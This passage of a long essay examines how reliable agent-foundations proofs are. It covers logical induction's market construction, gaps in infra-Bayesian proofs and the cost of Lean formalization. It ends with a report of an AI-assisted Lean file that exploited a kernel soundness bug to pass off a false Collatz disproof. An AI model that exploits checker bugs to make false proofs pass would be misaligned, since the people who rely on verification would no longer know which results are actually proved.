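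Two of the other slips are misprints. In one lemma, the symbol for the distance between two histories appears where the argument needs the time at which they first differ. In another, the text describes a policy as a choice of action for every infinite history, although agents act after finite ones. Taken literally, the second lemma is false if the agent has more than one action, because the argument needs a countable list of histories and there are uncountably many infinite ones. Anyone who knows the subject would understand that "finite" was meant.

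Gelb wrote this section to make the older proofs clearer, and two people commented on a draft. It still contains at least two repairable gaps, though the index lists it as a ten-minute read. This fits Eberl's experience that any sizeable proof has a few such faults. It also suggests that formalizing the five original proof posts, which are much longer and denser, would produce a long list of corrections. None of the faults in Gelb's proofs is a reason to doubt a theorem.

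### Cheaper checks than formalization

Some of the newer theory has appeared in ordinary papers. LessWrong's index lists one from May 2024 on linear infra-Bayesian bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the payoffs, and one from April 2025 on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. Both entries link to a preprint server, where papers are posted without refereeing. But a self-contained paper is much easier to send to a referee than a chain of forum posts, and it may also reach specialists in learning theory who have no connection with the authors.

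A referee would be a useful independent reader, although Lamport's count shows that refereeing is far from a guarantee of correctness. Referees also have limited time, and these appendices take a long time to check. It might be most useful to ask a referee to check the statements and one or two central proofs properly, and to skip the routine lemmas.

AI systems can now read informal proofs cheaply, including a 46-minute appendix that might bore a human reader. Suppose that a result has a 13% chance of being wrong, as in Lamport's sample, and that an AI reader would catch 60% of such errors, roughly the rate that *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports. If the AI finds no error, the chance that the result is wrong falls to about 6%, which would be worth an afternoon's work.

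A clean report from an AI reader would be rare, because AI readers also flag several unconfirmed problems per paper. They may catch a smaller share of the errors in infra-Bayesian proofs, whose definitions are spread over several long posts. But an author knows the subject and can dismiss a false alarm quickly, so running an AI reader over all the proof posts seems worthwhile even if most of the problems it flags turn out not to be errors.

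Trying a theorem on small examples, as Diffractor did with lim inf, takes even less work. A constant function equal to −1 refutes the product rule, and two nearby points on a line show that "and" isn't continuous. Each example takes a few lines and requires no special software. An author could routinely test every new statement on a constant function, a negative function, a single state, the natural numbers and a convergent sequence of points.

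This kind of test finds false statements, which are the errors most likely to change what anyone should believe. It cannot detect a faulty proof of a true theorem. No example could have revealed the unjustified limit in Gelb's proof, because the result about learning is true.

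## Logical induction: how the proof is built and where an error could lie

Infra-Bayesian proofs are spread over many posts, some of which replace parts of others. *Logical Induction* is a single paper with one central definition, one algorithm that satisfies it, and many theorems that follow from the definition. Its central proof is short enough for us to go through in full and see where it might contain an error.

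### The market and its traders

Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a deductive process, a program that keeps a finite list of sentences and may add to it each day. They suggest picturing mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a curated database. In their standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the natural numbers.

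A market is a computable rule that gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1 each day. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, but many sentences never reach the list, so the paper values a trader's shares in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true.

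A trader is a sequence of formulas, one for each day. The formula for day n takes the prices through day n and gives the number of shares to buy or sell. It can use addition, multiplication, maxima and a restricted kind of division. These operations are all continuous, so a trade can't jump as a price changes. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down the formula for day n in time polynomial in n.

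A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence joins the list on day t, the trader can never lose more than t/2 dollars, and from then on each new share adds 50 cents to its net worth in every plausible world.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if the list never includes φ or ψ alone.

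A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The main theorem is that, for every deductive process, some computable market satisfies this criterion.

### Prices at which a trader gains almost nothing

The algorithm has three parts. The first, MarketMaker, sets the day's prices against a single trader whose formula it knows.

Given any list of prices for the sentences the trader might trade, we can raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, and then limit the result to between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can buy only sentences that already cost $1 and sell only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world.

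The proof needs traders to be continuous because of sentences such as χ, defined as "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys χ when its price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will trade at every price and always be right. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

The unchanged prices may be irrational numbers, but the market's prices must be rational. If the trader buys ½ − p² shares at price p, it stops trading only at 1/√2, or about 0.7071. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of rational prices in turn until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world on day n. At a price of 0.7, this trader buys 0.01 shares and gains 0.003 if the sentence is true. That is acceptable on day 8, when the limit is about 0.0039, but not on day 9. A price of 0.707 is acceptable through day 14.

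The search always ends, because the gain is at most zero at the exact fixed point and changes continuously with the prices. The trader's total gain over all days is less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

### Budgets and the trading firm

MarketMaker defeats one trader, but the criterion covers infinitely many, so the algorithm combines them all into a single trader, TradingFirm. Adding up all the traders' trades wouldn't work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited profits.

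The second part of the algorithm, Budgeter, prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. It shrinks any trade that could lose more than the trader has left, and permanently stops the trader once its original trades could have lost b or more in some plausible world. Suppose b is 3, the trader is already down 2 in one plausible world, and today's trade would lose another 4 there. Only 1 is left, so Budgeter shrinks the trade to a quarter of its size and stops the trader from the next day on.

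There is no general way to calculate how much a trader will ever risk, so TradingFirm includes every trader with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Trader number k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). Since no version can lose more than its budget, the total loss is at most

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · b = (Σₖ 2^(−k)) · (Σ_b b · 2^(−b)) = 1 · 2 = 2.

The second sum starts ½ + ½ + ⅜ + ¼ and approaches 2. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same constant in their proof, where TradingFirm's net worth is always at least 2^(−k−b) times the net worth of any single version, minus 2.

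If we replaced the weights 2^(−b) with 1/b², their total would still be finite, but the possible losses would add up to a multiple of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite.

Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Its possible losses have a limit, so for some whole number b Budgeter never interferes with it. Its profits have no limit, even after multiplication by a small weight, and the other versions can lose at most 2 in total. So TradingFirm exploits the market too. But each day the algorithm computes TradingFirm's formula from past prices and then has MarketMaker choose new prices against it, which keeps TradingFirm's total gain below 1. This is a contradiction, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

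Together, the two bounds limit how much a trader can gain. If trader k's losses always stay below b, it gains less than 3 · 2^(k+b) from day k, when TradingFirm first includes it. For the tenth trader and a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. No single bound covers every trader, but this does no harm here because the criterion only requires each trader to have its own bound. The Higgs theorem failed without a common bound because stability required one. The guarantees for traders late in the list are still weak.

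### Convergence as a worked example

"Logical Induction" proves properties of logical inductors by assuming a property fails and describing an efficiently computable trader that would profit from the failure. One of the simplest properties is convergence, which means the price of every logical sentence approaches a limit.

If the price of φ doesn't approach a limit, there are rational numbers p and ε > 0 such that the price is below p − ε infinitely often and above p + ε infinitely often. The paper's trader buys at the low prices and sells at the high ones, always holding between zero and one share. Without that limit, a trader that bought 10 shares before selling, then 100, then 1,000, could profit every time and still face unlimited possible losses along the way.

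If the price is below p − ε, the trader buys whatever it needs to hold one full share. If the price is above p + ε, it sells everything. It does nothing between p − ε/2 and p + ε/2, and in the two remaining ranges it makes part of the trade, so that its behaviour is continuous. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, one cycle might go like this:

| Day | Price | Trade | Shares held | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
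| 2 | 0.42 | Buys 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.252 |
| 3 | 0.38 | Buys 0.4 | 1 | −0.404 |
| 4 | 0.50 | None | 1 | −0.404 |
| 5 | 0.57 | Sells 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.176 |
| 6 | 0.63 | Sells 0.6 | 0 | 0.202 |

The trader buys only at prices at least ε/2 below p and sells only at prices at least ε/2 above p. If V is the total number of shares it has bought and sold, its cash is therefore at least (ε/2)V − p, where the −p covers the cost of the share it may still be holding. Shares can't have negative value, so the trader's net worth in every world is also at least this amount, which is never below −1. Since the holding goes from 0 to 1 and back infinitely often, V grows without limit, and so does the trader's net worth. The trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion.

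Another property, non-dogmatism, is that the price of φ doesn't fall to 0 in the limit if the theory can't refute φ. If it did, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, halving the maximum each time. It would spend at most $1 in total and own ever more shares. The trader might never collect any money, because the list might never include φ, but its net worth would grow without limit in plausible worlds where φ is true.

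### How far an error could spread

The proof of convergence uses the logical induction criterion but does not use MarketMaker, Budgeter or TradingFirm. If it contained a mistake, the algorithm would still produce a logical inductor, and the mistake would not by itself invalidate the proof of non-dogmatism. For convergence and a few other main properties, Garrabrant and colleagues give two proofs: a self-contained one in the body of the paper and a shorter one in the appendix that relies on more machinery.

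The properties aren't completely independent. One theorem is that if a program can efficiently generate a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even when the proofs are far too long to have reached the list by then. The main text deduces this from the theorem behind the 10% probability for digits of π. A mistake in the π theorem could therefore affect this one, though the appendix gives a second proof. A mistake in the machinery shared by the appendix's proofs could affect more theorems.

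Coherence, another main property, means that the limiting prices define a probability measure on the worlds consistent with the theory. It depends on convergence. The proof shows that the probabilities of two incompatible sentences add up correctly, then cites a 1964 result by Haim Gaifman to obtain a measure. LF-duality failed at a similar point, because finite additivity didn't guarantee countable additivity. The step is sound here because the space of worlds is compact. If we divide the worlds where some sentence is true into infinitely many disjoint sets, each defined by a single sentence, compactness implies that all but finitely many are empty.

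An error in the construction would be more serious. The theorems about logical inductors would still follow from the criterion, but we would no longer know that any logical inductor exists. If none exists, they would all be vacuously true, as with the original infra-Bayesian logic, which turned out to have no models. A formalizer with limited time should check the construction first.

### Where a formal check would be hardest

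The construction works for any collection of traders that a program can list, whether or not they run in polynomial time, so a wrong estimate of a running time can't affect the existence theorem. Running times matter in the proofs of the properties, which have to show that the profitable trader is efficiently computable. They often address this in only a sentence or two.

The paper says that a program can write the convergence trader's formula for day n in polynomial time, because the formula consists of n copies of a few equations. This is correct if each equation can refer to earlier results by name. That is probably the intended reading, since the paper describes its formulas as a generalization of arithmetic circuits, which allow such references.

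A formalizer could easily define a formula in Lean as a tree, in which every intermediate result has to be written out again wherever it appears. Suppose the trader holds h shares, buys a fraction a of what it lacks and sells a fraction s of what it has. Its new holding is

h + a(1 − h) − sh,

which contains h three times. The written-out formula triples in length every day, and by day 21 it contains the starting value about 3.5 billion times. Rewriting the new holding as a + (1 − a − s)h leaves one copy of h and makes the length polynomial again.

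This rewriting doesn't obviously help with the trader behind the result about digits of π. Each of its trades depends on all its earlier trades in sentences that may still be undecided, so the tree can double in size every day. Lean would accept the definition that uses trees, but that definition might give a smaller class of traders and therefore a weaker criterion. The formalizer would notice only when they couldn't prove that this trader is efficiently computable.

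Rational approximation also matters for computability, because Budgeter has to decide whether a trader's possible loss has reached exactly b. It can do this by arithmetic when prices are rational, but if it had only better and better approximations to an irrational price, the check might never finish. A formalizer could first use the exact fixed points to prove that a market satisfying the criterion exists, and deal with computability afterwards.

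The paper's argument that a program can run Budgeter contains a small mistake if it is taken literally, as it would have to be in Lean. Budgeter's output depends on which worlds are plausible. Only finitely many sentences matter on a given day, so a program can test every combination of truth values for them. The paper's test searches for truth values of the basic sentences that reproduce the combination, but it checks only the sentences that the combination makes true. A combination in which "1 + 1 = 2" is false could therefore pass even after that sentence has joined the list of proved sentences.

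If someone programmed this test as written, a trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" every day would appear to be at risk of losing more and more money. Budgeter would eventually stop it, and the market could go on underpricing a theorem that was already proved. The definition of Budgeter uses the correct condition, so the test can be repaired by comparing every sentence that matters. In Lean, the proof that the program computes Budgeter would fail until someone fixed the test.

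Another problem arises if the list becomes inconsistent, which the definition of a deductive process permits. No world is then plausible, but Budgeter shrinks a trade by an infimum over all plausible worlds. In Mathlib, the infimum of an empty set of real numbers is 0, so Budgeter would cancel every trade, even those that it should leave unchanged according to one of the lemmas. The main theorem is still true, because once no world is plausible, no trader's net worth takes new values, so no trader can exploit the market. The lemma needs either an extra hypothesis or a different convention.

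Some steps of the proof also need a bound that holds in every plausible world. The argument that a trader with budget b never loses more than b starts by supposing that it loses more in one plausible world. It then applies a lemma that requires a bound in every plausible world, but the bound is stated only for that one. Budgeter's rule does supply the bound in all of them, so adding one line fixes the gap.

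None of these faults threatens the existence theorem. The construction relies on Brouwer's theorem, finite calculations and two convergent series, and it's hard to see where a fatal error could be. A formal check would probably find a few details to correct.

The theorems about a market's beliefs about its own prices seem riskier. One example is self-trust, which is roughly the property that a logical inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least p on the assumption that its later probability for that sentence will be above p. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this would be false with a sharp threshold, so the theorem uses a gradual one. Suppose the sentence is "my probability for this sentence on that later day will be below 50%". On the assumption that the later probability will be at least 50%, the sentence is false and should have a probability near 0.

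This statement had evidently been tested on an awkward example, which is reassuring. But the theorem combines self-reference, expected values and several approximation errors that vanish only in the limit, so a small change in its wording could make it false. We would probably learn more from checking the proofs of such theorems, which are in the appendices, than from checking the construction.

### Revisions and related derivations

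The central definition of logical induction seems to have been stable from August 2016 to July 2017. An abridged early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues is dated August 6, 2016, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released the full paper that September, announcing it on its blog (MIRI, 2016). In July 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) described the criterion in the same terms, with polynomial-time traders, limited risk and unlimited profits. By contrast, the definition of an inframeasure changed when Diffractor repaired LF-duality. Logical induction doesn't seem to have had a comparable correction.

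The paper's acknowledgments list thirteen people for comments and discussions, including the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, as well as Kosoy and Appel, who later developed infra-Bayesianism. The list doesn't show whether any of them checked the proofs. *logical induction incomplete* is an unfinished guide on the Alignment Forum, intended to go through the whole paper and supply the mathematics it assumes. Writing such a guide is a good way to find gaps, at least in the parts it covers.

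Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who used a betting market as a learning algorithm in 2012.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) uses a similar method to predict a sequence of observations. An incomplete model constrains some features of the sequence and leaves others open, like the infra-Bayesian hypothesis "Every other bit is a 0". Each model has its own gamblers, whose bets are certain to make money if the model is true of the environment. The main theorem shows that forecasts based on a countable set of such models converge, much as Bayesian forecasters come to agree as they see more data.

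This is some evidence that forecasting with betting strategies is sound, because the theorem applies to a different problem. But it isn't a second proof that logical inductors exist, and it isn't clearly independent. Kosoy had an email address at the same institute and based the forecasting method on principles from earlier work. A shared misunderstanding could have affected both papers.

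## Machine-checked results nearest to agent foundations, and the cost of the missing ones

Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of any theorem about logical inductors or inframeasures, though an unannounced partial attempt may exist in a code repository. The best substitutes are formalizations of related theorems, one of which answers a question that Vanessa Kosoy asked in 2026.

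### A question of Kosoy's, answered in Lean

Kosoy's recent work includes programs that predict the next letter of a sequence. GreaterWrong's *agent foundations* index of forum posts lists the first paper in this series. The goal is a predictor that runs quickly and makes few mistakes on any sequence with a short description, so it matters a lot which descriptions are allowed.

We can describe some sequences by copying. Three statements describe 01010101… at any length: the first letter is 0, the second is 1, and every later letter equals the one two places before it. In general, each statement either gives a single letter or sets the letters at one evenly spaced list of positions equal to those at another. We can call the smallest number of such statements that describe a sequence its copying size.

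Another kind works by interleaving, which takes letters from several shorter sequences in turn. Interleaving abc, AB and 1234 gives aA1bB2c, which stops there because AB has run out. The shorter sequences can themselves be interleavings, and a program can use the same one many times. The interleaving size is the smallest number of links between sequences and their parts that such a program needs.

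On a sequence of length n, the number of mistakes Kosoy's fast predictor makes is at most a constant times the copying size times log n. No known fast predictor has a similar guarantee for the interleaving size. If the copying size were never much larger than the interleaving size, Kosoy's predictor would provide both guarantees. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, proved that the copying size is at most a constant times n^(1/3) times the interleaving size, and asked whether the factor n^(1/3) is the best possible.

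*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) proves that the copying size is at most 2n^(1/4) times the interleaving size, and that for every large enough n some sequence of 0s and 1s comes close to this ratio. For a trillion letters, n^(1/3) is 10,000 and n^(1/4) is 1,000. Because some sequences come close to the ratio, the factor must grow like a power of n, which is too large to give the predictor a useful guarantee.

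The power 1/4 comes from a short calculation. A part that an interleaving program uses several times appears in the full sequence along several evenly spaced lists of positions, for example 1, 3, 5, … and 0, 4, 8, …. Suppose the letter with index t lands at position st + i in one list and at s\*t + i\* in another, where s is larger than s\* and i\* is smaller than s\*. The list with the larger spacing can reach that letter first only if st + i < s\*t + i\*, which implies (s − s\*)t < s\*. Multiplying by t gives

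t² ≤ (s − s\*)t² ≤ s\*t ≤ st + i < n,

so t is less than √n. The letters that are expensive to copy therefore have small indices. Mayer deals with them one at a time up to a cutoff proportional to a number μ, and in blocks after that. The cost per link is then roughly μ + √n/μ, which is smallest when μ is n^(1/4). For a trillion letters, both terms are 1,000.

Mayer formalized every definition, statement and proof step of this argument in Lean, using only Lean's standard axioms. A guide in the code repository matches each numbered step to its Lean version and lists the differences in form. The project also formalized two of Kosoy's results, one of which is that the copying size never exceeds the interleaving size for a restricted class of programs. Mayer reports no error in either. Kosoy's n^(1/3) bound was also correct, though a stronger bound was possible.

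This is encouraging, but it is a poor test of whether Lean would expose errors in older proofs. AI agents found Mayer's constructions, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code, so there was no long-standing human proof to correct. OpenAI's Codex found errors in three of its four full audits of the paper, and these were corrected and rechecked. Mayer also noticed a missing converse while reading the arguments. Mayer doesn't describe the errors from the audits, so we can't tell whether Lean would have caught them or whether they were only in the prose.

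Mayer's paper also uses a different kind of mathematics. It involves finite words, counting and a little probability with random bits, and it doesn't require choosing a topology on a space of functions, which is where the error in LF-duality occurred.

### Debate, commitment and betting

The oldest of the nearby projects comes from Google DeepMind and concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a weaker judge. An early model of debate gave the debaters unlimited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replaced it with a protocol that limits the debaters' computing power as well as the judge's, and lets an argument depend on random answers from an oracle. The oracle could represent a person who says yes to a given question with some fixed probability.

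*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves in Lean that the debate protocol reaches the right answer with sufficiently high probability. The theorem covers K-Lipschitz computations, in which a small change in the oracle's probabilities changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. If K is 10 and no oracle probability changes by more than 0.001, the final probability changes by at most 0.01. The protocol needs a condition like this because a judge can only estimate the oracle's probabilities from samples.

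The Lean theorem is slightly stronger than the published one because it reaches the same conclusion while assuming less about the computation. The paper's definition compares every pair of similar oracles, while the Lean version compares similar oracles only with the actual one. The formalizers report no error in the original argument.

The Lean proof leaves out part of the paper's claim about efficiency. It counts how often each participant consults the oracle, but not other computing steps or memory use. It also represents randomness with distributions that have finitely many possible outcomes, which avoids measure theory. Both simplifications are sensible ways to finish a project, and both would be tempting for logical induction. But counting queries wouldn't be enough there, because the logical induction criterion is about traders that run in polynomial time.

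Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* uses Lean for a problem about cooperation. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters who cooperate each get a stag worth 4. A hunter who gives up on the stag gets a hare worth 3, whatever the other does, and one who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If each thinks the other is equally likely to wait or leave, waiting earns 2 on average, so both settle for a hare. Now suppose both hunters must state their choice to a program that controls what they do. It sends them after the stag if both say "cooperate", and after hares otherwise. Saying "defect" always earns 3, while saying "cooperate" earns 4 or 3, so offering to cooperate never earns a hunter less than defecting.

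Ondras proves a result of this sort for every two-player game with the payoff order of a Stag Hunt and for a version with any number of players. The theorem assumes a trusted oracle that reports truthfully. In Lean, this assumption is an explicit condition, and Ondras supplies one oracle that satisfies it and one that doesn't. The first example matters more because it proves that the condition can be met. Kosoy's original infra-Bayesian logic had no models, and a formalizer who tried to construct one would have discovered this. Whether a real device would report truthfully is an engineering question, and the paper only sketches a design for such a device.

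The classical theorem closest to logical induction's market is about prices on a single day. It assumes finitely many possible outcomes and assets. An arbitrage is a set of trades that costs nothing, can't lose money and makes money in at least one outcome. The theorem is that no arbitrage exists exactly when some probability distribution gives every outcome a positive chance and makes each asset's price equal to its expected payoff (ignoring interest). If a share in φ costs 60 cents and a share in "not φ" costs 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and is sure to collect $1. No probabilities match these prices, because 0.6 and 0.3 don't add up to 1.

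*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) describes a Lean proof of this theorem, in a module of about 200 lines, that depends only on Lean's standard axioms. The proof is short because the prices are fixed and the argument needs only linear algebra. In logical induction, each day's trades depend on that day's prices, so finding suitable prices requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Traders also have infinitely many days in which to profit.

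Aumann's agreement theorem, a related result about beliefs, is also available in Lean. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an AI-maintained archive of formalized mathematics, cites a 2026 formalization of it. Roughly, the theorem is that if two people started with the same beliefs, and their current probabilities for something are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal.

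The debate proof is the only case here where formalizers put an existing research argument about AI into Lean. They changed a definition but kept the argument. This is only one paper, and its authors may have been unusually careful, since Irving co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the original debate proposal. These projects show that people can formalize this kind of theorem, but they provide little evidence about how many errors a formalizer would find in the forum proofs.

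### What the libraries already cover

Much of the ordinary probability theory needed to formalize infra-Bayesianism is ready to use. A Markov kernel gives a probability distribution for each possible state, such as the distribution of tomorrow's weather given today's. An environment in infra-Bayesianism has this form: it gives a distribution over the next observation for each history so far. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes how Mathlib defines these kernels and uses them to build conditional distributions. Anyone formalizing Diffractor's product rule would need these.

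An agent's policy and an environment together determine each next step, but the theory needs a single distribution over infinite histories. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem shows that one exists. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean and uses it to construct products of any family of probability measures. A formalizer in 2020 would have had to do this work before reaching the first infra-Bayesian definition.

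There is also some decision theory to build on. formalproofs' *Basic Probability Formalization in Lean* proves that stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone, can be optimal and that dynamic programming can find them. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) works towards formalizing reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *From Agents to Axioms* describes FormalSLT, a Lean library with 412 theorems and lemmas about how well conclusions drawn from a sample apply to new data. The papers on infra-Bayesian bandits might be able to use some of these results.

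Sets of distributions need more work. Gelb's *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets* proves that a small change in a policy causes only a small change in the resulting set of distributions over histories. The proof requires a distance between distributions and then a distance between sets of them. *Measure and Probability Theory* (2025), the documentation of Isabelle's probability library, covers convergence of distributions. It also covers measures whose total mass is at most 1, which Kosoy's logic uses for its predicates. Isabelle might be a reasonable alternative to Lean for that part of the theory.

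Mathlib has several forms of the separation theorem that LF-duality needs, but a formalizer would probably have to build the strict topology for the repaired version. That means defining it, proving that Hahn–Banach applies and identifying the continuous linear functionals. This mathematics is already known, but it would still have to be proved in Lean. The formalizer would then have to add the definitions that only this theory uses, including a-measures and inframeasures.

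No standard library contains the central object of logical induction. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) has to define markets, deductive processes, efficient computability and traders before it can state its criterion. Markets and traders are straightforward to define once we have sentences and truth assignments. The existence proof works for any computable list of sentences, so it doesn't need Peano arithmetic, but it does need Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Isabelle has had a proof of that theorem for years, so a Lean user who couldn't find one in Mathlib could translate the Isabelle proof.

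Efficient computability is harder to formalize. Polynomial time is easy to define for a Turing machine, but the proofs about logical inductors have to combine many programs and bound the running time of the result. General mathematics libraries offer little help with this. The debate project avoided the problem by counting oracle queries. A formalizer of logical induction could also postpone it until after the existence proof, because that proof works for any list of traders.

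Projects outside agent foundations may formalize some of the missing material. Tau Ceti, incubated by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, aims to formalize as much mathematics as possible in a single library written entirely by AI systems. The strict topology would fit such a library well, but outside projects are much less likely to formalize a market over logical sentences.

### The danger of assuming the missing theorems

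Assuming a theorem that is missing from the library takes less work than formalizing its proof. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a machine learning paper, has Lean proofs of all five of its theoretical results, with no `sorry`. Where Mathlib lacked a standard result or had it in an inconvenient form, the paper adds it as an axiom with a reference to the literature. Lean checked the reasoning that connects the axioms to the conclusions.

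This is reasonable if the axioms are true and copied correctly, but it would have been dangerous for the December 2020 proof of LF-duality. The faulty step turned a linear functional into a measure, which is the sort of textbook fact that a formalizer in a hurry would assume. If the formalizer had taken as an axiom that every positive linear functional continuous in the sup norm comes from a measure, without requiring compactness, Lean would have accepted the rest of the proof, and the formalization would have appeared to confirm an invalid argument.

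The finitely additive functional behind the lim inf example contradicts the axiom. Once someone had constructed it in Lean, they could have derived a contradiction and, from that, any statement. Listing the axioms behind the theorem would have shown that it depended on this one, but a person would still have had to notice the missing word "compact".

Mayer handled borrowed results more safely. Where a formal argument depends on a published comparison that nobody on the project had formalized, the theorem includes the comparison as a hypothesis. Logically this is much the same as an axiom, but anyone who wants to use the theorem will see the assumption in its statement.

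### What it might cost

A few recent projects report how long their proofs are and what it took to write them:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Time | Cost of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's theorem, with three proofs | Over 42,000 | Three months | Not given |
| A theorem in plasma physics | 10,445 | 10 days | About $6,300 |
| Grothendieck's vanishing theorem | 5,061 | 35 days | About $15,000 |

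De Finetti's theorem is the closest of these to agent foundations. It concerns an infinite sequence of random observations whose order doesn't matter, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The theorem is that any such sequence behaves as if a distribution were picked at random and every observation were then drawn independently from it. In *Three Roads to de Finetti’s Theorem in Lean 4*, Freer (2026) formalized three proofs from a textbook, with extensive help from Claude and GPT models. All three had to reach the same intermediate result before a shared ending, which gave Freer a check on each.

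It is probably longer than one proof needs to be. *Exchangeability*, the project's code repository, describes one of the three routes as having the lightest dependencies, so someone who wanted only the theorem could have chosen that one. The code could probably also make better use of what Mathlib already had, according to the project's announcement in a January discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026).

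The other two figures come from *Clawristotle* (2026), a pair of projects in which Vasily Ilin worked with several AI systems. The plasma theorem is that, for colliding charged particles in a box with periodic boundaries, the smooth steady states are those in which the particles' velocities follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. Ilin (2026) reports 229 human prompts and 2.8 billion tokens, the units of text that language models process. Claude Code wrote 99% of the Lean code, and the automated prover Aristotle proved 111 of the harder lemmas.

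By the projects' own figures, the price per line varies widely, from about 60 cents for the plasma proof to about $3 for the vanishing theorem. Shorter code isn't necessarily cheaper, since someone may have paid to have it shortened. At these rates, 5,000 lines would cost between $3,000 and $15,000, and a library as long as Freer's would cost between $25,000 and $125,000.

The existence theorem for logical inductors is probably at the lower end of this range. The argument is short, so several thousand lines of code seems a fair guess if the formalizer leaves computability for later. The theorems about self-trust would be harder because they also need running-time bounds. The full paper could easily take more code than de Finetti's theorem.

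LF-duality on compact spaces should also take fairly little work, because Mathlib covers most of what the proof uses. The version for Polish spaces would take more, and the formalizer would first have to ask Diffractor for the proofs. Covering the five original proof posts, the December theory and the 2022 revision would probably require a project at least as large as Freer's. That is still probably far less work than it would have taken when Diffractor posted the first proofs in 2020, before AI systems could write most of the code.

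The cheapest formalization may be the least useful for finding errors. In the plasma project, according to Ilin, the AI model Gemini DeepThink produced the initial informal proof, which the other systems then helped turn into Lean. Given the statement of LF-duality, the same team might find its own proof and never look at Diffractor's. That would show that the theorem is true, but not whether the published proof had a gap. To check the written proof, the agents would have to follow it step by step and record every departure from it. Mayer's guide, which pairs each numbered step with its Lean version, shows that this is feasible, but there are no published figures for the added cost.

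The main obstacle may be expert time rather than money. In Ilin's projects, the human chose the theorem, fixed the definitions and audited the final statement. For infra-Bayesianism, those jobs need someone who can tell whether an infimum was meant to be pointwise, or whether a product rule was intended for negative payoffs. Perhaps a handful of people, including Kosoy and Diffractor, could do this reliably. Their time is more valuable than the computing budget, and a few weeks of it might be the largest part of the cost.

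## What a passing check leaves unverified

Suppose someone formalizes LF-duality and Lean accepts the proof. Lean might have a bug, or the formal statement might differ from the theorem Diffractor meant. Even if neither is the case, the check doesn't show that the theory needs the theorem.

### Bugs in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean accepted it.

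The file exploited a bug in the kernel, which failed to check part of one complicated kind of definition and so could accept a nonsensical expression there. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows, and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix an hour later, according to their own account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They describe the fault as an implementation bug and say that Lean's underlying logic is sound. The corrected release, version 4.32.2, came out the same day, according to its release notes (Lean, 2026). The fault was older than that summer's releases, since version 4.28.0 also accepts the bad definition, as shown in Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a page that compares how different checkers handle it.

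Someone writing ordinary Lean code was very unlikely to trigger this bug by accident. Lean's front end, which processes code before it reaches the kernel, would have caught the bad expression, so Kumar's file had to pass the definition straight to the kernel.

A second checker protects against a bug only if its author wrote the relevant part independently. Chris Bailey's nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, checked the part that Lean skipped, so it could have caught the false proof. A week-old copy of nanoda still accepted the proof because it also exploited an unrelated bug there, which Jeremy Chen had already reported and which was fixed in the current version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Carneiro's Lean4Lean didn't protect against the Lean bug because its code for this kind of definition was ported from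 the official kernel.

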